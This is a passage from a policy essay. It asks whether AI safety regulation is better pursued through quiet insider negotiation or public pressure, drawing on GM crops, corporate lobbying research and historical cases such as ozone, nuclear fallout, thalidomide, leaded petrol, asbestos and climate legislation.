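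Most expert advice contradicted this. The Commission's 2010 review of more than 130 research projects it had funded over 25 years concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. But in a Eurobarometer survey the same year, opponents of GM food outnumbered supporters by nearly three to one, and 70% of respondents called it fundamentally unnatural. The resulting rules are also inconsistent. Europe imports about 30 million tonnes of soya a year, mostly GM and mostly for animal feed, yet shops can sell meat from animals fed on it without a GM label.

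This resembles what Leicht fears for AI, but it doesn't show that the public misread the science. In *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (2001), Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues described focus groups in five countries. Participants asked who needed these crops, who would profit and why nobody had consulted them, and they cited mad cow disease as a reason to doubt official assurances. They did not demand zero risk. An earlier EU-wide survey, published in *Nature* as *Europe ambivalent on biotechnology* (1997), found that support for a use of biotechnology depended more on whether people thought it useful and morally acceptable than on how risky it seemed. A safety assessment doesn't cover those questions, so voters could accept the assessment and still reject the crops.

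This explanation suits ordinary opponents better than the most determined ones. Philip Fernbach and colleagues tested people in the United States, France and Germany for *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* (2019), and the title describes what they found. People who value consumer choice can also write a bad rule. In 2018 the EU's highest court held that the same law covered gene-edited plants, including some with small changes that could occur in nature. Negotiators did not agree to relax the rules for many of these plants until December 2025.

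The dispute doesn't fully support Leicht's advice, either. Officials had handled GM crops quietly, and their decision to approve the maize with so little support gave critics a reason to distrust the whole system. Someone who wants to stop advanced AI might find the dispute encouraging, because public pressure held back GM crops in Europe for more than 25 years. But farmers in the United States and Brazil grew the crops anyway, much as Leicht expects AI development to move abroad after an American pause.

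### Why business tends to win when politics is quiet

The strongest evidence against Leicht's approach comes from Pepper Culpepper's research on corporate control. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Culpepper compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan treat hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. The four countries ended up with very different rules, but in each the managers of large firms got the rules they preferred, often against strong political opposition and largely regardless of which party governed.

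Managers know more than legislators about how companies work, so politicians and journalists defer to them. Governments also invite them onto the committees that write the rules. Culpepper thought that this deference and managers' lobbying capacity mattered more than campaign donations. In 1997, for example, the Dutch Peters Committee was supposed to write a voluntary code of good corporate governance. A former chief executive led it, and it included representatives of listed companies, pension funds and the stock exchange but no trade unions. Dutch companies largely ignored its forty recommendations. Scholars of finance call this a failure of self-regulation, but Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of Culpepper's book, explains that managers got what they most wanted, which was to keep their defences against takeovers.

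Culpepper contrasted this with executive pay, where managers have the same expertise but voters care about the outcome. In a 2013 Swiss referendum, 68% of voters backed binding shareholder votes on pay and a ban on golden handshakes, although business associations opposed them. Culpepper concluded in the book's last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, that in general "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

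Takeover rules in four countries are narrow evidence for a claim about politics in general, but American evidence points the same way. Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024), in *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, examined 666 votes in the House of Representatives between 2005 and 2018. Normally, about $11,000 more from groups that opposed the position of a member's constituents was associated with an 8-point rise in the share of votes cast against those constituents. When a disaster, mass shooting or terrorist attack pushed politics out of the news, the rise was 21 points. They inferred constituents' views mainly from local political donors, who are richer than most voters, though the measure matched Californian ballot results well. The timing of disasters is largely chance, so the extra 13 points are good evidence that public attention restrains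 politicians.

The advantages that Culpepper described are unusually large for AI companies. These companies employ many of the leading experts, and they can run tests on their models that outsiders can't repeat.

### Whether safety advocates can win quietly

Leicht replies that AI safety advocates are not "scrappy NGOs" fighting the tobacco industry. They have wealthy donors, good policy ideas and contacts in Washington. They also have a threat, because companies that refuse to compromise now may face a much angrier public later. He therefore tells the industry that blocking every rule would be a mistake, and admits that if it does, advocates of regulation have a rational reason to draw more public attention to AI policy.

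Groups other than business have won this way before. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) discusses research showing that Denmark's strongest trade unions also do well in private bargaining. Culpepper adds that deference to business weakens when companies disagree with one another, as AI companies do over regulation. But Danish unions have large memberships and can leave private talks to fight in public if a deal is bad. Safety advocates have a similar option only if voters would respond, and some of their allies are trying to make that happen.

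Advocates also seem to have weak access to officials in some places. Officials in Brussels and London meet industry representatives far more often than they meet advocates, and in the United States the industry also spends heavily on elections. Advocates did better in California, but the negotiation over SB 53 followed a very public fight over SB 1047. Leicht's approach may work best soon after such a fight, when politicians still want a law and the public has stopped following the details.

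Public attention is more reliable for stopping a bill than for writing one, as Leicht and Lovett agree. A broad coalition defeated a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws partly because its members only had to agree that they opposed it. Advocates could use public pressure to block industry bills and draft their own through quiet negotiation, though companies may be less willing to negotiate with people who have just campaigned against them.

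### The democratic objection

Even if quiet bargaining produced better rules, it would delay the public's say on a technology that could change most people's lives. Leicht says this worries him too, but he argues that voters elect representatives to work out solutions during their terms and can then judge the results. He wants to give politicians until at least the run-up to the 2028 presidential election to try.

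Representative government handles most technical law this way, and a bill can have public hearings and recorded votes even if few people follow it. But Leicht also suggests that donors use their influence to keep politicians from raising an issue, which makes it harder for voters to learn that there is an issue to judge. Culpepper's account of democracy also gives cause for concern, because it holds that voters influence a government only when it thinks they are paying attention, and that they depend on the media to tell them what it is doing. Ruth, the bus driver, could hardly hold her congressman to account for a rule on internal testing that no newspaper had mentioned.

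Leicht's period of quiet may be short. In a ChinaTalk interview before the midterms, he predicted that politicians would enter 2027 convinced they had to do something about AI before the next election. Attention to AI was already rising quickly by October 2026, so legislators may have to write many of the technical rules with the public watching.

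## Expert warnings that led to regulation

Long before AI, scientists warned about ozone depletion, nuclear fallout, the drug thalidomide and recombinant DNA, and governments responded with new rules. The public was frightened in some of these cases and only mildly interested in others, so comparing them offers some evidence on whether regulation needs public pressure. These cases can't show how often warnings succeed, because they exclude the warnings that governments ignored.

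### Ozone and the Montreal Protocol

In June 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so a thinner ozone layer would cause more skin cancer.

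The paper drew little reaction until the two chemists held a press conference that September. Rowland warned that a tenth of the ozone layer could disappear within 50 years, and the story made headlines around the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning*. The chemists also called for a boycott and a ban on CFCs in convenience sprays. Worried readers knew what to demand and could act the same day by buying a roll-on deodorant instead of a spray. In November an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, petitioned a federal agency for an immediate ban.

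DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, replied with a full-page advertisement: "Before a valuable industry is hypothesized out of existence, more facts are needed" (quoted in EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*). The president of one aerosol company suggested that the KGB had orchestrated the criticism. Rowland kept his research grants and joined the National Academy of Sciences in 1978, but for the next decade government and industry panels rarely invited him. The experiments on advocacy and credibility did not test the effect of years of attacks like these.

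Consumers and companies moved faster than the federal government. In June 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and Oregon became the first state to ban them. Emissions from aerosols fell 41%, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). The EPA and two other agencies issued the federal ban in March 1978, less than four years after the paper. The ban eventually removed nearly half of American CFC use, the EPA reported in the Federal Register (1993).

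Cheap substitutes made this much easier. But European companies sold CFC-free sprays in the United States while industry in Europe denied that alternatives existed (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). Most European governments had the same science and access to the same substitutes but did not ban CFC sprays. American consumer pressure is a likely reason for the difference, although European governments also wanted to protect their own chemical companies.

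Public interest faded once the sprays had changed. In 1980 the EPA proposed to restrict other uses of CFCs, but new reports from the National Academy of Sciences cut the expected ozone loss from 16% to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration was reluctant to regulate. However, the earlier attention had led Congress to amend the Clean Air Act in 1977, and the amendment, which was still in force, required the EPA to act on threats to the ozone layer even without scientific certainty. In *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, Pielke gives Radford Byerly, a congressional staff member, much of the credit for this wording. The Natural Resources Defense Council later used the law to sue the EPA for failing to act.

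In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone above Antarctica was disappearing every spring, far faster than anyone had predicted. Farman told reporters that CFCs were to blame, although nobody had yet proved it. The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that negotiators left the ozone hole out of the treaty talks because its cause was unknown. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), the political scientist Karen Litfin argued that the hole still influenced the talks by making a cautious policy seem more reasonable. In September 1987, 13 years after the first paper, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998.

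Public alarm played a smaller part this time. In a poll taken three months after the signing, Americans ranked ozone depletion 14th out of 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half expressed serious concern. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously the following March. Pielke concludes that an issue can produce major action without being a top public priority, which supports the case for quiet politics. But DuPont had already lost a good deal of business because of the public's reaction in the 1970s, and its managers had reason to fear this would happen again.

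The argument inside the American government was about costs. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that the president's economists found inaction far more expensive than regulation. One estimate put the benefit of a freeze on CFCs followed by a 20% cut at $328 billion, counting only deaths from skin cancer. Industry put the cost of a freeze at about $1 billion. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2019) gives this calculation as a main reason for American support. Opponents in the cabinet also hurt their own case. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead, and the press ridiculed the idea for days. Reagan had a skin cancer removed in 1985, which may have made the subject more personal for him.

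Historians disagree most about DuPont, which broke with the rest of the industry in 1986 by supporting an international limit on CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains this largely by profit. CFCs had been a poor business since American demand for aerosols collapsed. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies could make them. Customers wouldn't pay that price while CFCs were still available, so DuPont needed a treaty to create a market for substitutes.

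Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the negotiations, rejects the idea that workable substitutes made the treaty possible in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011). DuPont had stopped its research on alternatives around 1980, and in mid-1986 it gave the EPA the same discouraging assessment as in 1979. Later that year it accepted something like a freeze, but it protested throughout the negotiations that it had never agreed to a 50% cut. The main technical breakthroughs came from early 1988, because companies now faced a deadline. Parson traces the story of a secret DuPont breakthrough to a 1993 article, apparently an earlier paper by Maxwell and Sanford Weiner, which was based on interviews at DuPont's British rival ICI.

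The spending figures fit Parson's account fairly well. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) reports that DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, revived the programme in 1986, and spent more than $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989. Pielke quotes the head of DuPont's Freon division on "a billion-pound market", but he was speaking in 1988, after governments had created that market. In 1986, DuPont probably knew which chemicals were promising but not whether it could sell them. The two accounts agree that the threat of strict American rules came before DuPont changed its position, which is the more important point. AI companies, by contrast, have no replacement product that a ban on superintelligence would help them sell.

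### Nuclear fallout and the Partial Test Ban Treaty

On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific covered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, in radioactive ash. One of the crew died that September. For people further away, scientists worried most about strontium-90, which the body absorbs as if it were calcium. It fell with the rain onto pasture, passed into cows' milk and collected in children's bones and teeth. In 1957 the Nobel-winning chemist Linus Pauling began a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. When he presented it to the United Nations in January 1958, more than 9,000 scientists had signed it.

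In December 1958 the Greater St. Louis Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and residents, began asking parents to send in their children's milk teeth so that a laboratory could measure the strontium-90 in them. Each child received a badge saying "I gave my tooth to science". The survey eventually collected about 320,000 teeth (Munz, 2021, *Harvard University research revives use of decades-old famous St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey*). The first results, published in *Science* in November 1961, showed that strontium-90 had risen steadily in children born during the 1950s.

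The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, maintained that fallout added little to natural radiation. The physicist Edward Teller argued that the country needed tests to develop better weapons, and he later testified against the treaty. Critics of the tests risked their reputations. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee summoned Pauling and demanded that he name the people who had helped him collect signatures, but he refused.

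The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the Americans followed. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sought an agreement. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow and agreed in less than two weeks on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 that September, six years after Pauling began his petition.

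Popular accounts often overstate the tooth survey's influence. The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) states that the survey "ultimately persuaded" Kennedy to sign the test ban treaty. The Missouri Encyclopedia is more careful about the treaty but suggests that the survey probably also contributed to President Eisenhower's earlier pause in testing. That pause began in the autumn of 1958, shortly before the survey did, so the survey could at most have helped to prolong it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. Nobody could have known this when the Senate voted on the treaty, because children usually keep their first teeth until they are about six.

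Before the vote, the survey's organisers sent results to Kennedy's science adviser, and Eric Reiss, a doctor at Washington University in St. Louis, presented findings to the Senate. In his televised speech on the treaty, Kennedy spoke of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones". PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage* cites this as evidence of the survey's influence, but acknowledges that he was already seeking a ban. In the same speech, Kennedy listed fallout second among four reasons for the treaty, after reducing world tension and before preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and limiting the arms race.

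Historians divide along similar lines. Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), argues that protest in many countries pushed governments into test-ban talks that they would otherwise have avoided. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), treats the test-ban treaty as part of a settlement between the great powers, mainly about preventing Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. Kennedy also hoped that a ban would slow China's weapons programme.

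The Cuban missile crisis probably explains the treaty's timing better than public fear does, since Americans had worried about fallout since the mid-1950s without getting a treaty. But the idea of a limited ban came before the crisis. Eisenhower had suggested an atmospheric ban in 1959, and the United States and Britain had proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere, space and the seas in August 1962, two months before the crisis. Years of public pressure had kept the subject on the agenda, so negotiators had a text to return to when Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted a success.

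Public fear may also help explain what the treaty left out. The treaty stopped most of the fallout but allowed underground tests, and the United States conducted more tests after 1963 than before. Negotiators allowed these tests partly because they couldn't agree on inspections to detect them. But much of the protest ended once the fallout stopped. The historian Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) describes how quickly Americans lost interest in nuclear weapons after the treaty, even though both sides kept building them. A campaign that relies on a near-harm framing may win a rule against the visible harm and then lose its supporters before anyone deals with the larger danger.

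### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell company applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in other countries also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. Under a 1938 law, a company could begin selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey found the safety evidence weak and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day period each time. She became more suspicious when she read in a British journal that some patients taking the drug had suffered nerve damage. Merrell complained to her superiors, but she continued to withhold approval.

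In November 1961 the German doctor Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and the manufacturer withdrew it in Germany. Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University, travelled there to investigate. She warned American doctors and testified before a House subcommittee in May 1962, but the press paid little attention. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* recounts that eight months after the withdrawal, most Americans still knew nothing about the danger and thousands were taking the drug, because the drug company Merrell had given samples to doctors.

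On 15 July 1962 the *Washington Post* put Kelsey on its front page under the headline "Heroine of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off Market". The reporter, Morton Mintz, had received a tip, reportedly from the staff of Senator Estes Kefauver. His article contained little that Taussig hadn't already told Congress, but it had a heroine with a photograph, a company to blame and a drug that readers might have at home. Newspapers across the country repeated the story. The drug eventually affected more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, about 17 of them in the United States, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*.

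Kefauver needed the publicity. He had been holding hearings on the drug industry since December 1959, at first mainly about high prices, and he introduced a bill in April 1961. Drug companies opposed it, and the American Medical Association argued that doctors should decide for themselves whether a drug worked. In June 1962, administration officials met industry lawyers and aides to other senators without telling Kefauver, and agreed on a much weaker version of the bill. Richard Harris, who followed the bill for *The Real Voice* (1964), described how close it came to failing.

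After the *Post* story, Kennedy asked for a stronger law, and both chambers passed one unanimously. He signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the article and nearly three years after the first hearing. Much of the law came from Kefauver's original bill.

| Provision | Kefauver's bill, April 1961 | Law, October 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must prove that a new drug works | Yes | Yes |
| Advertisements must disclose side effects | Yes | Yes |
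| Labels must show the drug's generic name | Yes | Yes |
| Government control over drug factories | Licences | Registration and regular inspections |
| Companies must license their patents to competitors after three years | Yes | No |
| Doctors must usually obtain patients' consent to receive experimental drugs | No | Yes |

The new rules on experiments dealt directly with the samples that Merrell had handed out. Companies also had to submit their plans for clinical trials before starting them, according to The University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping Watch*. But the law's best-known requirement, proof that a drug works, had nothing to do with what went wrong. Thalidomide was a reasonably effective sedative, but it was unsafe, and the existing safety law had kept it off the American market. Kefauver used a focusing event to pass a proposal he had written for another purpose. The public's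 anger didn't save the compulsory sharing of patents, the measure that most threatened company profits.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter offers a different explanation in *Reputation and Power* (2010). He found that in the 1950s FDA officials had begun to consider whether drugs worked, even though the law mentioned only safety. On this view, Congress partly confirmed what the agency's specialists were already doing, and Kelsey's stubbornness reflected habits her colleagues had developed. His account makes the disaster less important to the content of the law, but it doesn't explain why a bill that senators had gutted in June passed unanimously by October.

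The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making the remaining ones noticeably more effective. Other economists disputed his method. Even if he was right, the case only weakly supports Leicht's warning that public attention produces crude technical rules, because the requirement Peltzman criticised was drafted by Kefauver's staff more than a year before most Americans had heard of thalidomide.

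### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium related to those that live in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers worldwide to hold off on the most worrying experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most work could resume with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment.

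The organisers had invited journalists, and the coverage was more alarming than they had hoped. Newspapers "erupted with scare headlines", according to Time's *Doomsday*, and Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearings two months later. By then scientists had agreed on the outline of the rules. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued guidelines that prohibited some experiments and required stricter laboratory containment for others. Researchers with federal grants had to follow them or risk losing their funding. The guidelines came just under two years after Berg's letter, without Congress passing a law.

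Critics attacked the guidelines for opposite reasons. James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, had signed Berg's letter but soon decided that the restrictions were pointless. Others, including the Harvard biologist George Wald, thought scientists should not write their own rules. When Harvard planned a new laboratory for this work, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings and warned that "something could crawl out of the laboratory". Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed to suspend the riskier experiments while an eight-member citizens' board studied the matter.

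The board's members were residents with no background in the field. After months of questioning experts, they recommended letting the work continue. In February 1977 the city council overrode the mayor and adopted rules that Time described as only slightly stricter than the NIH guidelines. This case counts against the view that public involvement ruins technical policy, although a board that spends months on a question is very different from an election campaign.

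In early 1977, Congress seemed almost certain to pass a law. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, Kennedy's bill would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day. Such a law would have closed a gap in the NIH guidelines, which did not cover private companies. Most of the bills would have kept the NIH's safety standards, so scientists had already won the argument about what the rules should require and were now fighting over who would enforce them.

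Many biologists lobbied hard against the bills. New York State's legislature passed a restrictive measure, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it after pressure from Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University and others, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). The American Society for Microbiology organised much of the campaign in Washington. Scientists also presented new evidence that the risk was small. A group of specialists had concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of bacteria was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, and Stanley Cohen, one of the technique's inventors, reported that similar combinations of genes could arise naturally. Kennedy put off action on his bill in September 1977, and no federal law followed.

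Another reason for the failure, according to Xconomy, is that the chair of the House committee and the chair of the subcommittee shaping the bill disliked each other. The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), puts more weight on the lobbying. She argues that scientists publicised the reassuring evidence selectively, at a time when universities and companies had begun to see commercial value in the research. Stanford had already applied for a patent on the technique that Cohen helped to invent. These explanations are compatible. The feud delayed a bill with few determined supporters, and the scientists used the delay to weaken those supporters' resolve.

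Wright also offers a less flattering explanation for the guidelines, that scientists restricted their own work partly to stop outsiders from doing so. But Berg and his colleagues had raised the alarm voluntarily, and many of them lost research time because of it. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* recounts that when Berg was asked on television in March 1977 whether he regretted it, he said that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do".

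Of these cases, this one best supports the idea that experts can write rules without mass demand. But the conditions were unusual, because the people who understood the danger also ran the experiments, most of them worked at universities, and a single agency funded much of their research and could set terms. The NIH later relaxed the guidelines as years of experiments passed without a known outbreak, so nobody learned whether they would have worked against a serious hazard. Companies now build the most advanced AI systems largely with private money, which puts them in the same position as the laboratories that the NIH guidelines did not cover.

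## Expert warnings that were ignored or acted on late

Governments adopted their first rules within six years of the warnings about ozone, nuclear fallout, thalidomide and recombinant DNA, but they acted on other warnings much more slowly. The United States limited lead in petrol 48 years after scientists asked it to, and Britain banned the last type of asbestos a century after a factory inspector reported the danger. Public indifference doesn't fully explain these delays, because leaded petrol was front-page news almost from the start.

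### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. In October 1924 five men at a New Jersey refinery went insane and died after exposure to the concentrated additive (Kovarik, *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*). Alice Hamilton of Harvard, an authority on lead poisoning, and Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that exhaust fumes from leaded gasoline would also endanger the public.

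Newspapers covered the deaths heavily. According to the news site EHN, Henderson estimated that 30 tons of lead would fall on New York's Fifth Avenue every year. EHN also reports that Midgley joked about the danger and falsely insisted that only lead could raise an engine's power. Several cities and states banned the fuel. In May 1925 its makers suspended sales, and the surgeon general called a conference in Washington.

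General Motors, Standard Oil of New Jersey and DuPont all had money in leaded petrol. The conference gave seven experts about eight months to answer the question. Howell, Chesley and colleagues examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds for a ban (*Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities Appointed by the Surgeon General*, 1926). They added that years of wider use might produce a different result and asked the government to keep studying the question. Congress never paid for that research, sales resumed, and newspapers stopped covering the issue.

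For the next 40 years, most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, medical consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. He held that the body naturally contains some lead, that lead does no harm below a certain level, and that anyone who disagreed should produce data. Few critics could, because hardly anyone outside the industry funded studies.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, began studying lead pollution because lead from the air kept contaminating the meteorite samples he used to calculate the age of the Earth. In *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* (1965), he estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as they would in an unpolluted world. Kehoe had mistaken a typical level for a natural one because everyone he examined was already contaminated. Patterson lost his funding from the oil industry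 and the Public Health Service, and in 1971 the National Research Council left him off its panel on lead in the air.

Concern about smog did more than Patterson's findings to end the delay. In 1970, with millions of Americans protesting against pollution, Congress ordered car makers to cut exhaust emissions by about 90%. They turned to catalytic converters. Lead ruins these, so General Motors now needed unleaded petrol. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol on health grounds. Ethyl sued, and in 1976 an appeals court ruled five to four that the agency could act on a serious risk without proof of harm. Between 1976 and 1980 the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37% as sales of leaded petrol dropped. Regulators cut the amount of lead allowed in petrol by a further 90% in the mid-1980s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

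Public attention to leaded gasoline peaked in 1925, when the evidence was weakest, and a short official study ended it. In 1970, public attention to a different kind of pollution helped the EPA gain powers that it could then use against lead.

### Asbestos

Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers. A few years later a London doctor, Montague Murray, described a patient who said that nine men from his workroom had already died, but nobody checked the claim. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* criticises Murray for treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety.

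The government finally investigated asbestos in the late 1920s. In *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs*, Merewether and Price (1930) found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 80% of workers with more than 20 years in the industry. Rules on dust followed in 1931, but they covered only certain factory processes, which left out most of the people who fitted asbestos in ships and buildings. Inspectors brought only two prosecutions in 38 years, according to The Independent.

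Few people outside the industry paid attention to the dangers of asbestos, since the victims were factory workers who died slowly and one at a time. Even so, when the epidemiologist Richard Doll used records from a Turner & Newall factory to link asbestos to lung cancer in 1955, the company tried to stop him from publishing.

The historian Peter Bartrip argues in *Too little, too late* that hindsight has distorted the history of asbestos regulation. Officials in 1931 were dealing with asbestosis, and for three decades their rules appeared to be working. Researchers in South Africa did not tie asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that can appear decades after slight exposure, until 1960. Bartrip is right that nobody in 1931 could have foreseen mesothelioma, but his argument does less to excuse the lack of enforcement, or the decades between the first reports of lung cancer in the 1930s and stricter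 rules in 1969.

In July 1982 British television showed *Alice: A Fight for Life*, a documentary about Alice Jefferson, who was dying of mesothelioma at 47 after working in an asbestos factory for a few months as a teenager. Ministers soon tightened the exposure limits. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos in 1999. Australia banned asbestos completely from 31 December 2003, according to the Asbestos and Silica Safety and Eradication Agency's *History of asbestos*. In the United States, a court struck down most of a 1989 ban because the EPA had not shown that the ban was the least burdensome option, and the agency did not ban the last imported type until 2024. By the time of the British bans, manufacturers had substitutes for most uses and sales had been falling for years, so asbestos use was already ending and the documentary probably sped that up.

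### Climate change from 1988 to the 1992 treaty

On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% certain that the world was warming and that chance could not explain it. The *New York Times* put him on its front page. Hansen, who would later accuse his colleagues of reticence, had spoken clearly, and his testimony turned a specialist topic into a political one within weeks. George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect during that year's presidential campaign.

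Four years later governments agreed on the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate (Council on Foreign Relations, *UN Climate Talks*). The US Senate approved it easily, largely because it set no binding limits on emissions. When the next treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, looked likely to include binding limits, oil, coal and car companies campaigned against it. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy, and President Clinton never submitted the protocol for approval.

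Hansen's warning was harder to act on than the one about CFCs. Coal and oil were harder to replace than spray cans, and the cost of limiting emissions would appear on almost every household's energy bills. But by 2009 supporters of a limit had a detailed bill, a sympathetic president and large Democratic majorities in Congress.

### Why the 2009–10 climate bill failed

The bill would have created a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. It passed the House in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate's Democratic leader gave up on it in July 2010 without holding a vote.

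In *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) blames a strategy that relied on insiders. Environmental groups and the heads of more than two dozen companies negotiated the details in a coalition called the US Climate Action Partnership. They assumed that business support would bring Republican votes. Other organisations ran advertisements about green jobs that rarely explained what the bill would do. In a May 2009 poll, only 24% of respondents said they understood the term "cap and trade". Opponents had a simpler message, that a "cap and tax" would cost each family up to $3,100 a year, and Tea Party activists took it to legislators' public meetings that summer.

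The coalition also weakened the environmentalists' bargaining position. A company could negotiate inside it while its trade association lobbied against the result. The environmental groups had no alternative to the coalition, so they kept making concessions. Advocates who negotiate quietly with AI companies could end up in the same position.

Skocpol's main evidence is a comparison with health reform, which became law in March 2010 under the same president and Congress, during the same recession. Its supporters had spent $47 million on Health Care for America Now, a network of unions and community groups in dozens of states. The climate campaign had more money but no equivalent network. When Democrats lost their sixtieth Senate seat in January 2010 and many wanted to retreat, local groups pressed them to pass the health bill.

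Eric Pooley replied in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*. He had followed the campaign as a journalist and then joined the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the groups she criticised. He said the partnership was only one part of the plan and the main reason the bill got through the House. Campaigners had also approached unions, churches and veterans, but those alliances stayed weak, and there was no time to build a movement before the opportunity passed. He called this a failure of execution, not strategy. Both think the bill lacked organised support outside Washington, so the distinction makes little practical difference.

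The climate blogger Joe Romm put most of the blame on fossil fuel companies, their allies in politics and the media. He argued in Grist that the biggest avoidable mistake was not using reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets a bill pass the Senate with 51 votes instead of 60. Skocpol answered in Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate* that more than two dozen Democrats had voted to rule it out. The vote was 67 to 31, according to The New Republic's *Who Killed Cap And Trade?*. This makes it hard to believe that a firmer president could simply have chosen reconciliation. It also doesn't prove that a mass movement would have changed those Democrats' minds, since many of them represented coal-dependent states.

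Another reply is that voters had good reason to dislike the bill. The Daily Beast's *Why Did Cap and Trade Fail?* argues that large cuts in emissions would have been painful, and that people didn't need climate sceptics to tell them so. Skocpol partly accepts this and recommends returning most of the revenue to citizens in annual cheques, so that they can see what they gain. Canada later tried something similar. *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (2022), by Matto Mildenberger and colleagues, found that Canadians often underestimated their rebates and that the payments had won the policy little support. Canada abolished the carbon charge on consumers in 2025.

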